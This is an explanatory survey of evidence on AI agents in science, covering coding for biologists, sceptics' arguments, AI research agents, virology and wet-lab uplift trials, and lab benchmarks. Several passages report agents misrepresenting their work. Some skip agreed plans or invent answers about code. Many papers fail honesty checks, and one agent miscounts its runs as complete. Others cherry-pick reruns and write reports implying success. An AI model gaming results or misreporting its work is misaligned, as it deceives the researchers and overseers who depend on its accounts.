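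Opinions can spread this way without any change in the models, so the timing alone does not show that they got better. The strongest evidence that they did comes from people who tried agents in 2025 and failed, then succeeded with newer ones. MHCflurry, a program that predicts which protein fragments the immune system can detect, depended on an ageing software library. In early 2025, Sergey Feldman tried to move the program to a newer library with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. He gave up after a week and about 200 recorded changes, having converted one component. Between January and March 2026, he and two colleagues completed the job with newer agents, which changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files. The new version's predictions were nearly identical to the old one's on all 315 test cases.

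Feldman later called the task "practically impossible until Opus 4.5" (a Claude model from November 2025) or its OpenAI equivalent. The second attempt also had better software around the model and a second agent to review the first one's work, but Feldman thinks the earlier model had been the main obstacle. Ewels likewise reports that his attempts at such rewrites in 2025 failed. Both had tried without needing a respected colleague to persuade them.

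Patro probably tried again that winter because of his colleagues' opinions, and he changed his mind because of the results. Price and convenience also helped. He did not want to pay for an agent until he had seen one succeed, and the free and $10 plans let him test one. He could also supervise an agent between his other duties as a professor.

He changed his mind about what the models can do but kept several other objections. He thinks AI companies violated copyright on a massive scale to train the models, and that students can now pass courses without learning anything. His success with Claude also worries him. He could correct its silly mistakes only because he had spent years writing such software by hand, and he fears an "expertise cliff" if students no longer get that practice.

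These accounts come from people for whom the agents worked, and researchers who quickly give up on an agent seldom write about it. The collection of case studies has the same bias, because the contributors chose and described their own projects after finishing them. OpenAI staff also led the work, and nobody repeated most of the measurements. Some prominent computational biologists, such as Steven Salzberg, remain unconvinced (see the next section).

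### Reports from other laboratories

By August 2026, a bioinformatics group at Flinders University in Australia that had written its own tools for over 20 years had stopped writing code by hand. *Vibe coding, vibe analysing, and the singularity* describes how the group sets goals and tests, and Codex does most of the rest. The author still occasionally has to remind Codex not to use a method whose running time grows with the square of the amount of data, which could mean a trillion comparisons for a million sequences. The group also lets agents download and analyse data, but says that AI "doesn't ask the interesting questions".

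A genomics programmer had a rougher time building a program with several agents over more than a month in spring 2026. In Biofinysics' *Good news* (2026), the programmer describes agreeing on a plan with an agent one evening and finding the next morning that it had skipped almost everything and done something else. Agents also made up answers to questions about the code, though asking "Is that true?" often got them to check the code properly. Having one agent check another helped only somewhat, because they tended to accept each other's excuses. "If agents were people working at people speed, you'd fire them," the programmer concludes. But the programmer also calls the tools amazing and sees no return to working without them, because they produce thousands of lines in one sitting and can usually fix a mistake once someone has found it.

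Some groups have turned such experience into rules. A group at Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, started a series of guides for scientists in October 2025. Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025) tells agents to make a program stop with a clear message when something is missing. For example, if the program cannot find the statistical model a user asked for, it must not use another one without telling the user. Ordinary software is often designed to keep running in such cases, but a wrong number can do more damage in science than a crash.

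The effect on the average laboratory is less clear. On the podcast *Trends from the Trenches*, Sonia Timberlake called the agents' capability in computational biology "enormous" but said their mean impact was "still quite low" in her experience. Theoretical neuroscientists may benefit sooner, because much of their work is writing and fitting models. According to The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought*, they can now describe a model in conversation and have working code in days instead of months.

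### First verdicts on Claude Science

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Science, which combines its agent with more than 60 ready-made connections to tools for genomics, protein research and other fields. For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed three scientists who had used it, at least two of whom had been given early access by Anthropic. All three intended to keep using it but had reservations.

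Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain cancer at the University of California, San Francisco, used it to search obscure databases for evidence that supported his group's findings. It then suggested next steps, which very often included the three he had in mind and a couple he had not thought of. Some of them led nowhere, but the group could find that out faster. He was less happy that it refused some questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours because of Anthropic's precautions against biological weapons. A more capable model would not necessarily answer them, since the refusals come from company policy.

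Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute in Seattle mainly used Claude Science for literature reviews, a use that Bender, Bergstrom and West had specifically opposed. Claude Science records how it arrived at each fact, which addresses part of their objection, and its reviews covered far more papers than a person could. But it could not read paywalled papers and sometimes made mistakes, so Lecoq's team had to check everything.

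Lecoq's main criticism was that Claude Science did not weigh evidence well. A good reviewer considers how sound each study is as well as how many support a claim, and he could only partly get it to do this. "It's not about predicting the next token anymore," he said. "It's about doubting the next token." He thought developers would have to build scientific method into the training itself.

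## Scientists who remain unconvinced

In *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism*, a blog post from spring 2026, the computational biologist Steven Salzberg grants that chatbots are remarkably good at writing code. ChatGPT had just needed a few seconds to write a short program that would have taken him at least half an hour. He objects to the much larger claim that neural networks trained on DNA can predict the effect of almost any mutation in the human genome. He is criticizing biological foundation models, so a reader could believe everything Patro reported about Claude and still agree with Salzberg.

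### Same DNA, different cells

Salzberg considers such predictions biologically implausible. Heart cells and neurons contain identical DNA but behave very differently, so the sequence alone cannot determine what a gene will do.

This is true of a model that receives only sequence. Evo 2, for example, compares a sequence with and without a mutation and produces one number for the whole body. If a mutation disables a switch that only heart muscle uses, researchers may be able to tell from the number that something is wrong, but not that the heart is affected.

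Other models also learn from laboratory measurements. Researchers measure, for example, how active each stretch of DNA is in several types of cell, then train a network to predict these measurements from the sequence, with separate outputs for each cell type. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome works roughly like this. Such a model makes different predictions for heart and brain from the same DNA because the training data supplied the missing context, but it has no output for a cell type that nobody measured.

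Predictions for new conditions have been a weak point. The Ars Technica article *Some AI tools don't understand biology yet*, from August 2025, reports on a comparison of AI packages that predict how active genes will be in cells under different conditions. They did no better than a very simple method. (A method of this kind might assume, for instance, that switching off two genes has the sum of the two separate effects.)

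Salzberg also calls the claims largely unfalsifiable. The genome has 3 billion letters, and each could change to any of three others, which makes 9 billion possible single-letter mutations. The experiments are slow and expensive, so he expects nobody to test more than a few. He compares the claims to those of acupuncture, though he says acupuncture's are more obviously implausible.

But testing a general claim doesn't require testing every case. If a developer says that a model classifies 90% of mutations correctly, 1,000 randomly chosen mutations are enough to check that figure to within about two percentage points. Developers do something similar when they keep whole chromosomes out of the training data and compare the model's predictions with measurements there. The main problem is that the available measurements are not a random sample. Many come from well-studied genes and from cells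 that grow easily in a dish, so a high score may not carry over to the rest of the genome. A model can also correctly predict which genes are active on a withheld chromosome and still wrongly predict how changing one letter affects them. Salzberg has a better point when he complains that nobody had independently verified the predictions in the recent papers.

Outsiders had tested some earlier DNA models, with poor results. In *DART-Eval*, Patel, Singhal and colleagues (2024) tested DNA language models on the parts of the genome that regulate genes. The tasks included predicting how active a stretch of DNA is in a particular cell type and how a mutation changes that activity. The models performed inconsistently, and on most tasks they offered no compelling gains over methods that needed far less computing power. This supports Salzberg's low opinion of the models, but it also shows that people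 can and do test such claims.

### Simpler models on the same tasks

Antonio Orvieto, who designs neural networks for long sequences at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, has similar doubts. In *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?* (2026), he cites a 2025 study in *Genome Biology* by Ziqi Tang and colleagues, who probed pretrained DNA models much as other researchers had probed the Othello network. They tested how well the models' internal numbers helped predict how cells regulate DNA and RNA, and found no substantial advantage over machine-learning methods from the previous decade.

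The loss formula suggests a likely reason. About 98% of the human genome does not code for proteins, and much of that seems to have no function that evolution has preserved. In such regions, a model can hardly do better than the loss of 1.39 it would get by guessing among four equally likely bases, except where the sequence repeats. A network can therefore lower its average loss by learning repeats that have little to do with how cells control genes. Hinton and Sutskever argued that good prediction requires learning about the world, but this works only if the next token depends on the part of the world one cares about. That is true of the last word of a detective story, but probably not of most letters in the genome.

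These results count against pretraining on raw DNA more than against prediction from DNA. The older methods that match or beat the foundation models also predict gene regulation from sequence, and many of them are neural networks too, but they are supervised, meaning they learn directly from measurements of what they predict. If predicting gene regulation from sequence were implausible in principle, these methods should fail as well. However, they need enough measurements for each task, and Orvieto concedes that they are less versatile. He thinks networks should be designed specifically for DNA, but his own group's attempts have so far brought only minor improvements on biological benchmarks.

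Salzberg also complains that AI groups build a model first and then look for a problem it might solve. By itself this is a weak objection, since scientists have often used instruments in ways their makers never planned. His worry about bias is more serious, because people who have invested heavily in a model want it to work and may not look hard for a duller explanation of a good score. Comparing the model with a simple method is one way to find one. He goes too far when he says that AI scientists cannot look inside their models at all, because researchers have done so with text models, as in the study of planned rhymes.

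### Wilke on prediction in biology

In his essay *We Still Can't Predict Much of Anything in Biology*, Claus Wilke, another computational biologist, discusses BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target. The editor Clara Collier summarised his view in an interview with Abhishaike Mahajan, who works for Noetik, a start-up that uses AI to develop cancer treatments. She said Wilke thinks that BindCraft is very good at what it does, but that it belongs to a long line of tools with similar promises, has many gaps, and still requires extensive testing and good judgement from scientists.

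In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan replied that BindCraft is transformative for well-characterised targets. Before it, researchers generated hundreds of thousands of random protein fragments, used AlphaFold to predict how each would fit the target, and kept the best. BindCraft greatly reduces that work. Mahajan accepts that this is not a new capability, and that BindCraft may do badly with proteins that have no fixed shape or that nobody has studied.

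Mahajan thinks that drug companies rarely lack candidates and that their main problem is the cost of testing them in people. He puts the failure rate of cancer drugs at 95% and hopes that models can help choose the patients most likely to respond. If the rate fell to 70%, a company would have to test three or four drugs for each success instead of 20. His employer sells this idea, but he says it has not clearly produced results yet. His view on whether AI can predict what a drug will do in a human body is therefore close to Wilke's.

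### One paper out of three

The week before Salzberg wrote his post, *Nature* had published a paper on the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI. It comes up with a machine learning project, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. For the main test, the researchers submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop, which rejected two. Salzberg points out that this workshop accepted 70% of submissions and that workshop reviewers at most glance at papers. He was astonished that *Nature* let the researchers call the work "a milestone in the centuries-long scientific endeavour".

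He is right that the test shows very little. If each paper had only a 20% chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would get in 49% of the time. The two rejections are also weak evidence that the papers were worse than usual, because three ordinary submissions, each with a 70% chance, would produce at most one acceptance 22% of the time.

Better-known conferences would not remove the problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes, although Sakana's researchers did disclose all three of their submissions. In 2025 another company, Intology, reported that a paper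 by its system Zochi had been accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a major conference on language technology, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

The AI Scientist's workshop papers date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. A newer system chose its own research questions and wrote five papers without scientific input from people. According to *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty low. Nobody had checked whether these reviewers' ratings matched human decisions. The paper concludes that such agents most need to improve at finding important questions.

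### Collins on new language

In his September 2026 essay *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed domains. These have fixed rules, or data that people have already cleaned and agreed on, and he includes chess, mathematics and protein folding among them. Researchers claimed in the 1980s that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins objects that the program was given figures that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out which observations to trust and what counted as a result.

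Collins thinks scientists settle such questions as a group and invent new language when they meet something unforeseen. In his view, intelligence exists in groups rather than in individual brains. English, for example, belongs to a society of speakers, and no single speaker controls how it develops. People acquire a group's knowledge by living in the group. LLMs almost pass for members because they work with language that these groups produced. But Collins argues that they cannot make a genuine discovery at the frontier without taking part in a community of practising scientists.

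The boundary between closed and open domains is hard to draw. Collins calls molecular biology "hypernormal" science, in which researchers no longer disagree about the basic entities and relationships and lack only the resources to explore them all. Salzberg thinks the models fail in this field because what a gene does depends on its context. There is also a risk that any discovery by a machine will make its domain look closed afterwards.

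Collins has already conceded mathematics, so proofs cannot refute him, but they do bear on how much contact with experts a model needs. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note on AI discoveries, quotes Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis. In that account, an employee who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to it. The note cautions that expertise can also enter through the training, the choice of problem and the checking of the proof.

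Evidence against Collins would have to come from an open domain. For example, an agent might be given raw measurements from a field in which scientists disagree about what matters. It would have to decide which measurements were noise and introduce a new category or quantity to describe the rest. Outside researchers would then have to adopt the new term because it helped them predict further experiments. Adoption is the harder requirement, since any chatbot can coin a term. Collins could reply that the agent had by then joined the community. That would save his claim about communities, but he would have to give up the claim that LLMs cannot do frontier science.

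### Agents with an open question

In a less ambitious test, Kirgis and colleagues examined whether agents can answer questions that scientists have chosen but whose answers are not yet public. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers about AI. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when new data in a table no longer resemble the old. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further money for experiments. The scientists who wrote the original papers then graded Claude's two papers like conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

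The agent did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. Its judgement was much worse. For the paper on personas, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it tried a few signals from inside a model, found they did not help, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called a "huge leap". When AI reviewers repeatedly rejected its drafts, it added caveats instead of changing the research. It stopped with more than half its budget for running costs unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults.

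Before they knew the results, twelve of the collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance. Their median estimate was 30%, so the rejections did not surprise most of them. The agent's engineering did surprise most of them, because nine of the eleven who answered that question had expected the agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them, and they published the reviews.

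*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with a similar outcome. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and listed the conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed an honesty check, for example because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. One agent planned to test four methods at two settings but left four of the runs out of its schedule. It then checked its progress against the schedule instead of the plan, and counted 41 of 41 runs as complete.

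The pass mark was very strict. A paper with a 98% chance of meeting each of 40 separate conditions would meet them all only 45% of the time, so many human papers might fail too. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the scientific conditions, 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed. That model also passed the full honesty check 11 times, while six of the nine agents never did. GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, which could have favoured it, although it failed all of its own under the original pass mark.

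Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous estimate, or 15% after adjusting for its slower training, while Claude Fable 5's method achieved no gain.

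Both models nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. They had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If someone runs a useless method ten times, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score by chance. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

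The comparison favors the humans in one respect, because Owen and Bye chose a human method that had worked. Nobody knows how many human teams would find an equally good one with the same resources. But a lack of ideas was not the models' only problem, since two newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the human paper and still could not match its result.

### When progress is easy to measure

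Agents did much better in a test that gave them a clear score to improve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data, to models and to 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each person or model proposed experiments, and the same coding agent carried them out, so programming skill made no difference. Each had up to 40 hours on one GPU.

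Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about 17 hours of GPU time to match what the expert achieved in 40. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months.

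Sceptics can point out that none of the 540 submissions examined for novelty contained a component new to the literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, most of which also combined published techniques, so the lack of invention may have more to do with the 40-hour limit than with the models. The experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored gains smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

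A clear measure of success seems to explain part of the difference from the other tests, but it cannot explain all of it, because Epoch AI's agents also had a score to improve and still failed. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the experts had been able to see their scores, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. The test also supplied the problems, as Gusev did for his nine projects, so it did not measure whether a model can choose a good one.

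Even the newest models have trouble with less well-defined work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried these two and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do all of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the evaluator METR on progress at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This could fit with the failures in open-ended research. If AI did half of the work a hundred times faster and people did the other half at their old speed,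 the whole would go about twice as fast, and further gains would have to come from the human half. Kapoor and Narayanan think that such bottlenecks may slow progress, but they leave open how many there are and how hard they would be to overcome. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

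## Biology tests that specialists misjudged in both directions

Patro, Gusev and Salzberg all judged the models after seeing what they could do. In two studies, biology specialists wrote down their predictions before they knew the results. They greatly underestimated how well the models would do on a written test in the first study, and overestimated how much the models would help beginners working in a laboratory in the second.

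### A written test of virology

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to work out what went wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it, which researchers usually learn from experience. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, built it with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists who took the test could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialties, but scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 43.8%. It outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by someone who later collaborated with SecureBio in this field.

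The test measures knowledge that specialists had thought hard to learn from books, but these scores do not mean that o3 would have been twice as good at running experiments. It still got more than half the questions wrong, and a virologist with a failed experiment can look at the cells again, ask a colleague or repeat a step, which a written question does not allow.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The survey asked when an LLM would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test, a higher standard than the individual average of 22.1%. The median answer was after 2030. The researchers then had virologists take the test in teams and found that o3 had matched a top-performing team by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than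 the median forecast.

Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and about three quarters reported expertise in laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Some were faculty members from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories. The generalists, whom the institute had invited because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, made the same mistake. Neither kind of experience seems to have helped people judge how quickly models were improving at such questions.

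Part of the error may have come from misjudging virologists rather than models. Nobody had yet measured how well a team of virologists would do, so respondents had to estimate that too. Anyone who assumed that the best team would answer nearly everything correctly had good reason to name a later date.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the second study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and gave the other 76 the internet without LLMs. Everyone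 first took a four-hour course in using LLMs, but nobody taught them the tasks or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three "core" tasks: growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for individual tasks.

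| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

So few people finished that the main result is imprecise. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more finishers in the LLM group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues chose the group sizes expecting success rates of about 40% with LLMs and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't show whether there was a moderate benefit or none.

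Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who completed all three core tasks had succeeded at both the DNA task and the virus task. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about 3% of the LLM group and 2% of the internet group would have done both. The actual rates were higher in both groups, which suggests that a few able people succeeded at both tasks. Having one or two more such people in the internet group by chance could have hidden a modest benefit from the models.

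The LLM group did better on smaller measures of progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of its members completed the step, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. The researchers then combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

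### What the forecasters got wrong

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of participants in each group would finish the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median forecasts. The last column divides the second figure by the first. This ratio is only a rough guide to the benefit that individual respondents expected.

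| | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Every group overestimated both success rates, but some of the errors are small enough to be due to chance. Without LLMs, 5 of 76 people finished, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so the overall forecast of 12% may have been about right. With LLMs, 4 of 77 finished, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. The forecast of 27% is far above that range and would have meant about 21 finishers.

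The virologists were the furthest off in both columns, yet they expected the smallest relative benefit from LLMs. Their ratio of 1.3 is close to the 1.42 that the trial's researchers later estimated for a typical task. Their main mistake was to overestimate beginners, as experienced people often do because they forget how much they once had to learn. Virologists also usually see beginners working with a supervisor nearby, and the trial's participants had none.

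The trial's designers made a similar mistake. Although they had consulted experts and run pilot tests, the work was considerably harder for novices than the designers had expected. They had also expected growing cells to be difficult, because researchers traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Experts apparently found it hard to judge which skills a person can learn alone.

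The ranking of the three groups is less certain than the overestimate. With only 17 virologists, a few different answers could have moved their median a long way. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers at random, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. There is therefore a fair chance that a different set of respondents would have produced a different order.

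Surprise at the written test results may have contributed to the second error. Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, four months after o3 matched the virologists, so respondents had a recent reason to expect a great deal from LLMs. One of the trial's senior authors wrote in the METR post that the trial's result surprised most domain experts and superforecasters, and that LLMs appeared to give less practical help than most experts had inferred from the benchmarks.

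Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the results and answered again. Their median forecast was that 7% of the LLM group would finish if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77. The respondents had moved almost all the way to the trial's result, although it came from models that were already out of date.

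### Why knowledge did not become skill

Active Site compares the written tests to a driver's manual, which someone can memorise without being able to drive. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a task or watching someone do it. For example, a cell culture may look unhealthy in a way that an experienced person sees at once but a beginner cannot describe. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, probably because videos can show movements that are hard to describe.

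Participants in the LLM group could upload images of what they saw, but 40% never did. Hong and colleagues found no sign that those who uploaded more images, or used the models more, did better at growing cells. Between the second week and the eighth, LLM users came to think that the models had helped them less, while people in the internet group, who worked without LLMs, became more confident that LLMs would have helped.

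Benchmarks also leave out a difficulty that beginners face before they start any laboratory work. Experts write the questions, so each one already contains the relevant facts in the right technical terms. A beginner has to notice which facts matter, put them into a question and judge whether the answer makes sense. In a separate trial published the same month, Zhang and colleagues tested novices on biology questions at a computer. *Novice Uplift?* points out that the trial's headline fourfold improvement was a rise from 5% to 17% correct. The models did better on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' knowledge, even though the test involved no laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary that compares the two trials, calls them the most rigorous attempts so far to measure such effects.

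The models also gave wrong answers. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the LLM group's conversations and notebooks. The analysts looked at the choice of materials and method, a part of the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many had requested several items, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

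| LLM group, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In the original count, 56 people chose correctly and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which makes the manual work look like the main obstacle. In the new count, only 29 chose correctly, so the success rate among them rises to 41%, and just over half of those who requested materials (31 of 60) had failed before their manual skill could matter. The 41% is probably too high as an estimate for everyone, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

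This failure resembles the wrong gene names that chatbots gave in 2023. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often produced incorrect sequences. They reported that LLM users first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but that those requests were correct about equally often. An LLM that confidently names the wrong item can save users time at first but lose them weeks later, particularly if they cannot recognise the mistake.

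So the trial is weaker evidence than it first appeared that manual skill is a lasting barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find a greater benefit. Better advice on the computer steps would remove one cause of failure, but only repeating the lab work would show how many of those people would then succeed. If many did, the revised 7% forecast for 2026 would be too low, and forecasters would have been wrong in both directions on the same trial.

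### Choosing the real result

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced an earlier test, BrainBench, of how well models can predict the results of experiments. It presents two versions of a neuroscience paper's summary, with the same background and method but different results, one real and one altered. Neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real and said how confident they were.

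The researchers calculated the perplexity of each version, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, so the models did not have to answer in words. For instance, if the real summary had a perplexity of 1.5 and the altered one 2.2, the model was right. BrainBench thus used LLMs purely as next-word predictors, and they beat the specialists. An LLM with extra training on the neuroscience literature did even better. Models were right more often when the difference in perplexity was large, so this difference could serve as a measure of confidence.

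This counts against the view that predicting words cannot yield knowledge about the world, since the words described experimental results. But choosing between two results is much easier than predicting one from nothing, because a random guess is right half the time and somebody has already picked the experiment and written down the answer. Models may also have an advantage that has little to do with neuroscience, because researchers wrote the surrounding text to fit the real result, not the altered one.

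*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) makes it harder to say what kind of skill language models showed on BrainBench. Its researchers trained models on scientific text in reverse order, and these models also excelled at the test. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners that do not depend on the structure of human language. That fits the high scores, but it leaves open whether the models learned patterns in how brains work, in how neuroscientists write, or both.

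A newer OpenAI test, Bio-Probe, avoids some of these problems. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported the hypothesis. It has no finished summary to compare with an altered one, and the answers cannot have been in published training text. With only 21 results, however, two models' scores would have to differ greatly for anyone to be confident that one model was better.

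### Newer models and laboratory work

The novice trial was already out of date when its results appeared in February 2026. Companies released four new frontier models while it ran, according to the METR post, and four people worked on it full time for over a year. The post suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what the faster written tests mean. Earlier bench trials were very small or short, and researchers know even less about how much LLMs help trained biologists at the bench. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is new research rather than an established technique.

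Most of the evidence on newer models therefore comes from tests of the thinking that surrounds an experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. An agent reads what the laboratory knew at the time and chooses the next step. Graders compare its choice with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria for each task.

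GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents scored between 18% and 30%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. When the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the agents often turned out to have the knowledge they needed. An experienced biologist might supply such a hint without thinking, but the novices in the Cambridge trial could not. This may be another reason they got so little from models that did well on expert questions.

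The scores probably make the agents look somewhat worse than they are. Reilly and colleagues, whose company, Gamow Labs, works on such agents, reworked any task that a model solved too easily, which partly explains the low average. They also treated the laboratory's decision as the right answer, although another experiment might have been just as good. Even so, the pattern matches the tests in which agents did all the engineering for an AI research project but settled on a method too early.

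In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 more routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. Many older tests used charts and images from published papers, which scientists choose because they show a result clearly. Everyday data include failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A model that reads published figures well may therefore be less helpful in everyday laboratory work, where scientists often first need to know whether the experiment worked.

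Scientists' own experience seems to fit this. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers were using AI a great deal, but that it was helping them less in the laboratory (discussed in Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Scientific American, September 2026).

Machines could eventually take over much of the manual work. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and coordinate the instruments that perform them. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), Turner notes how much the laboratory still relied on human expertise. People had set it up, prepared and restocked its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. A person making a request may need little laboratory skill, but only because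 others have already used theirs to set up the equipment. The demonstrations also involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells.

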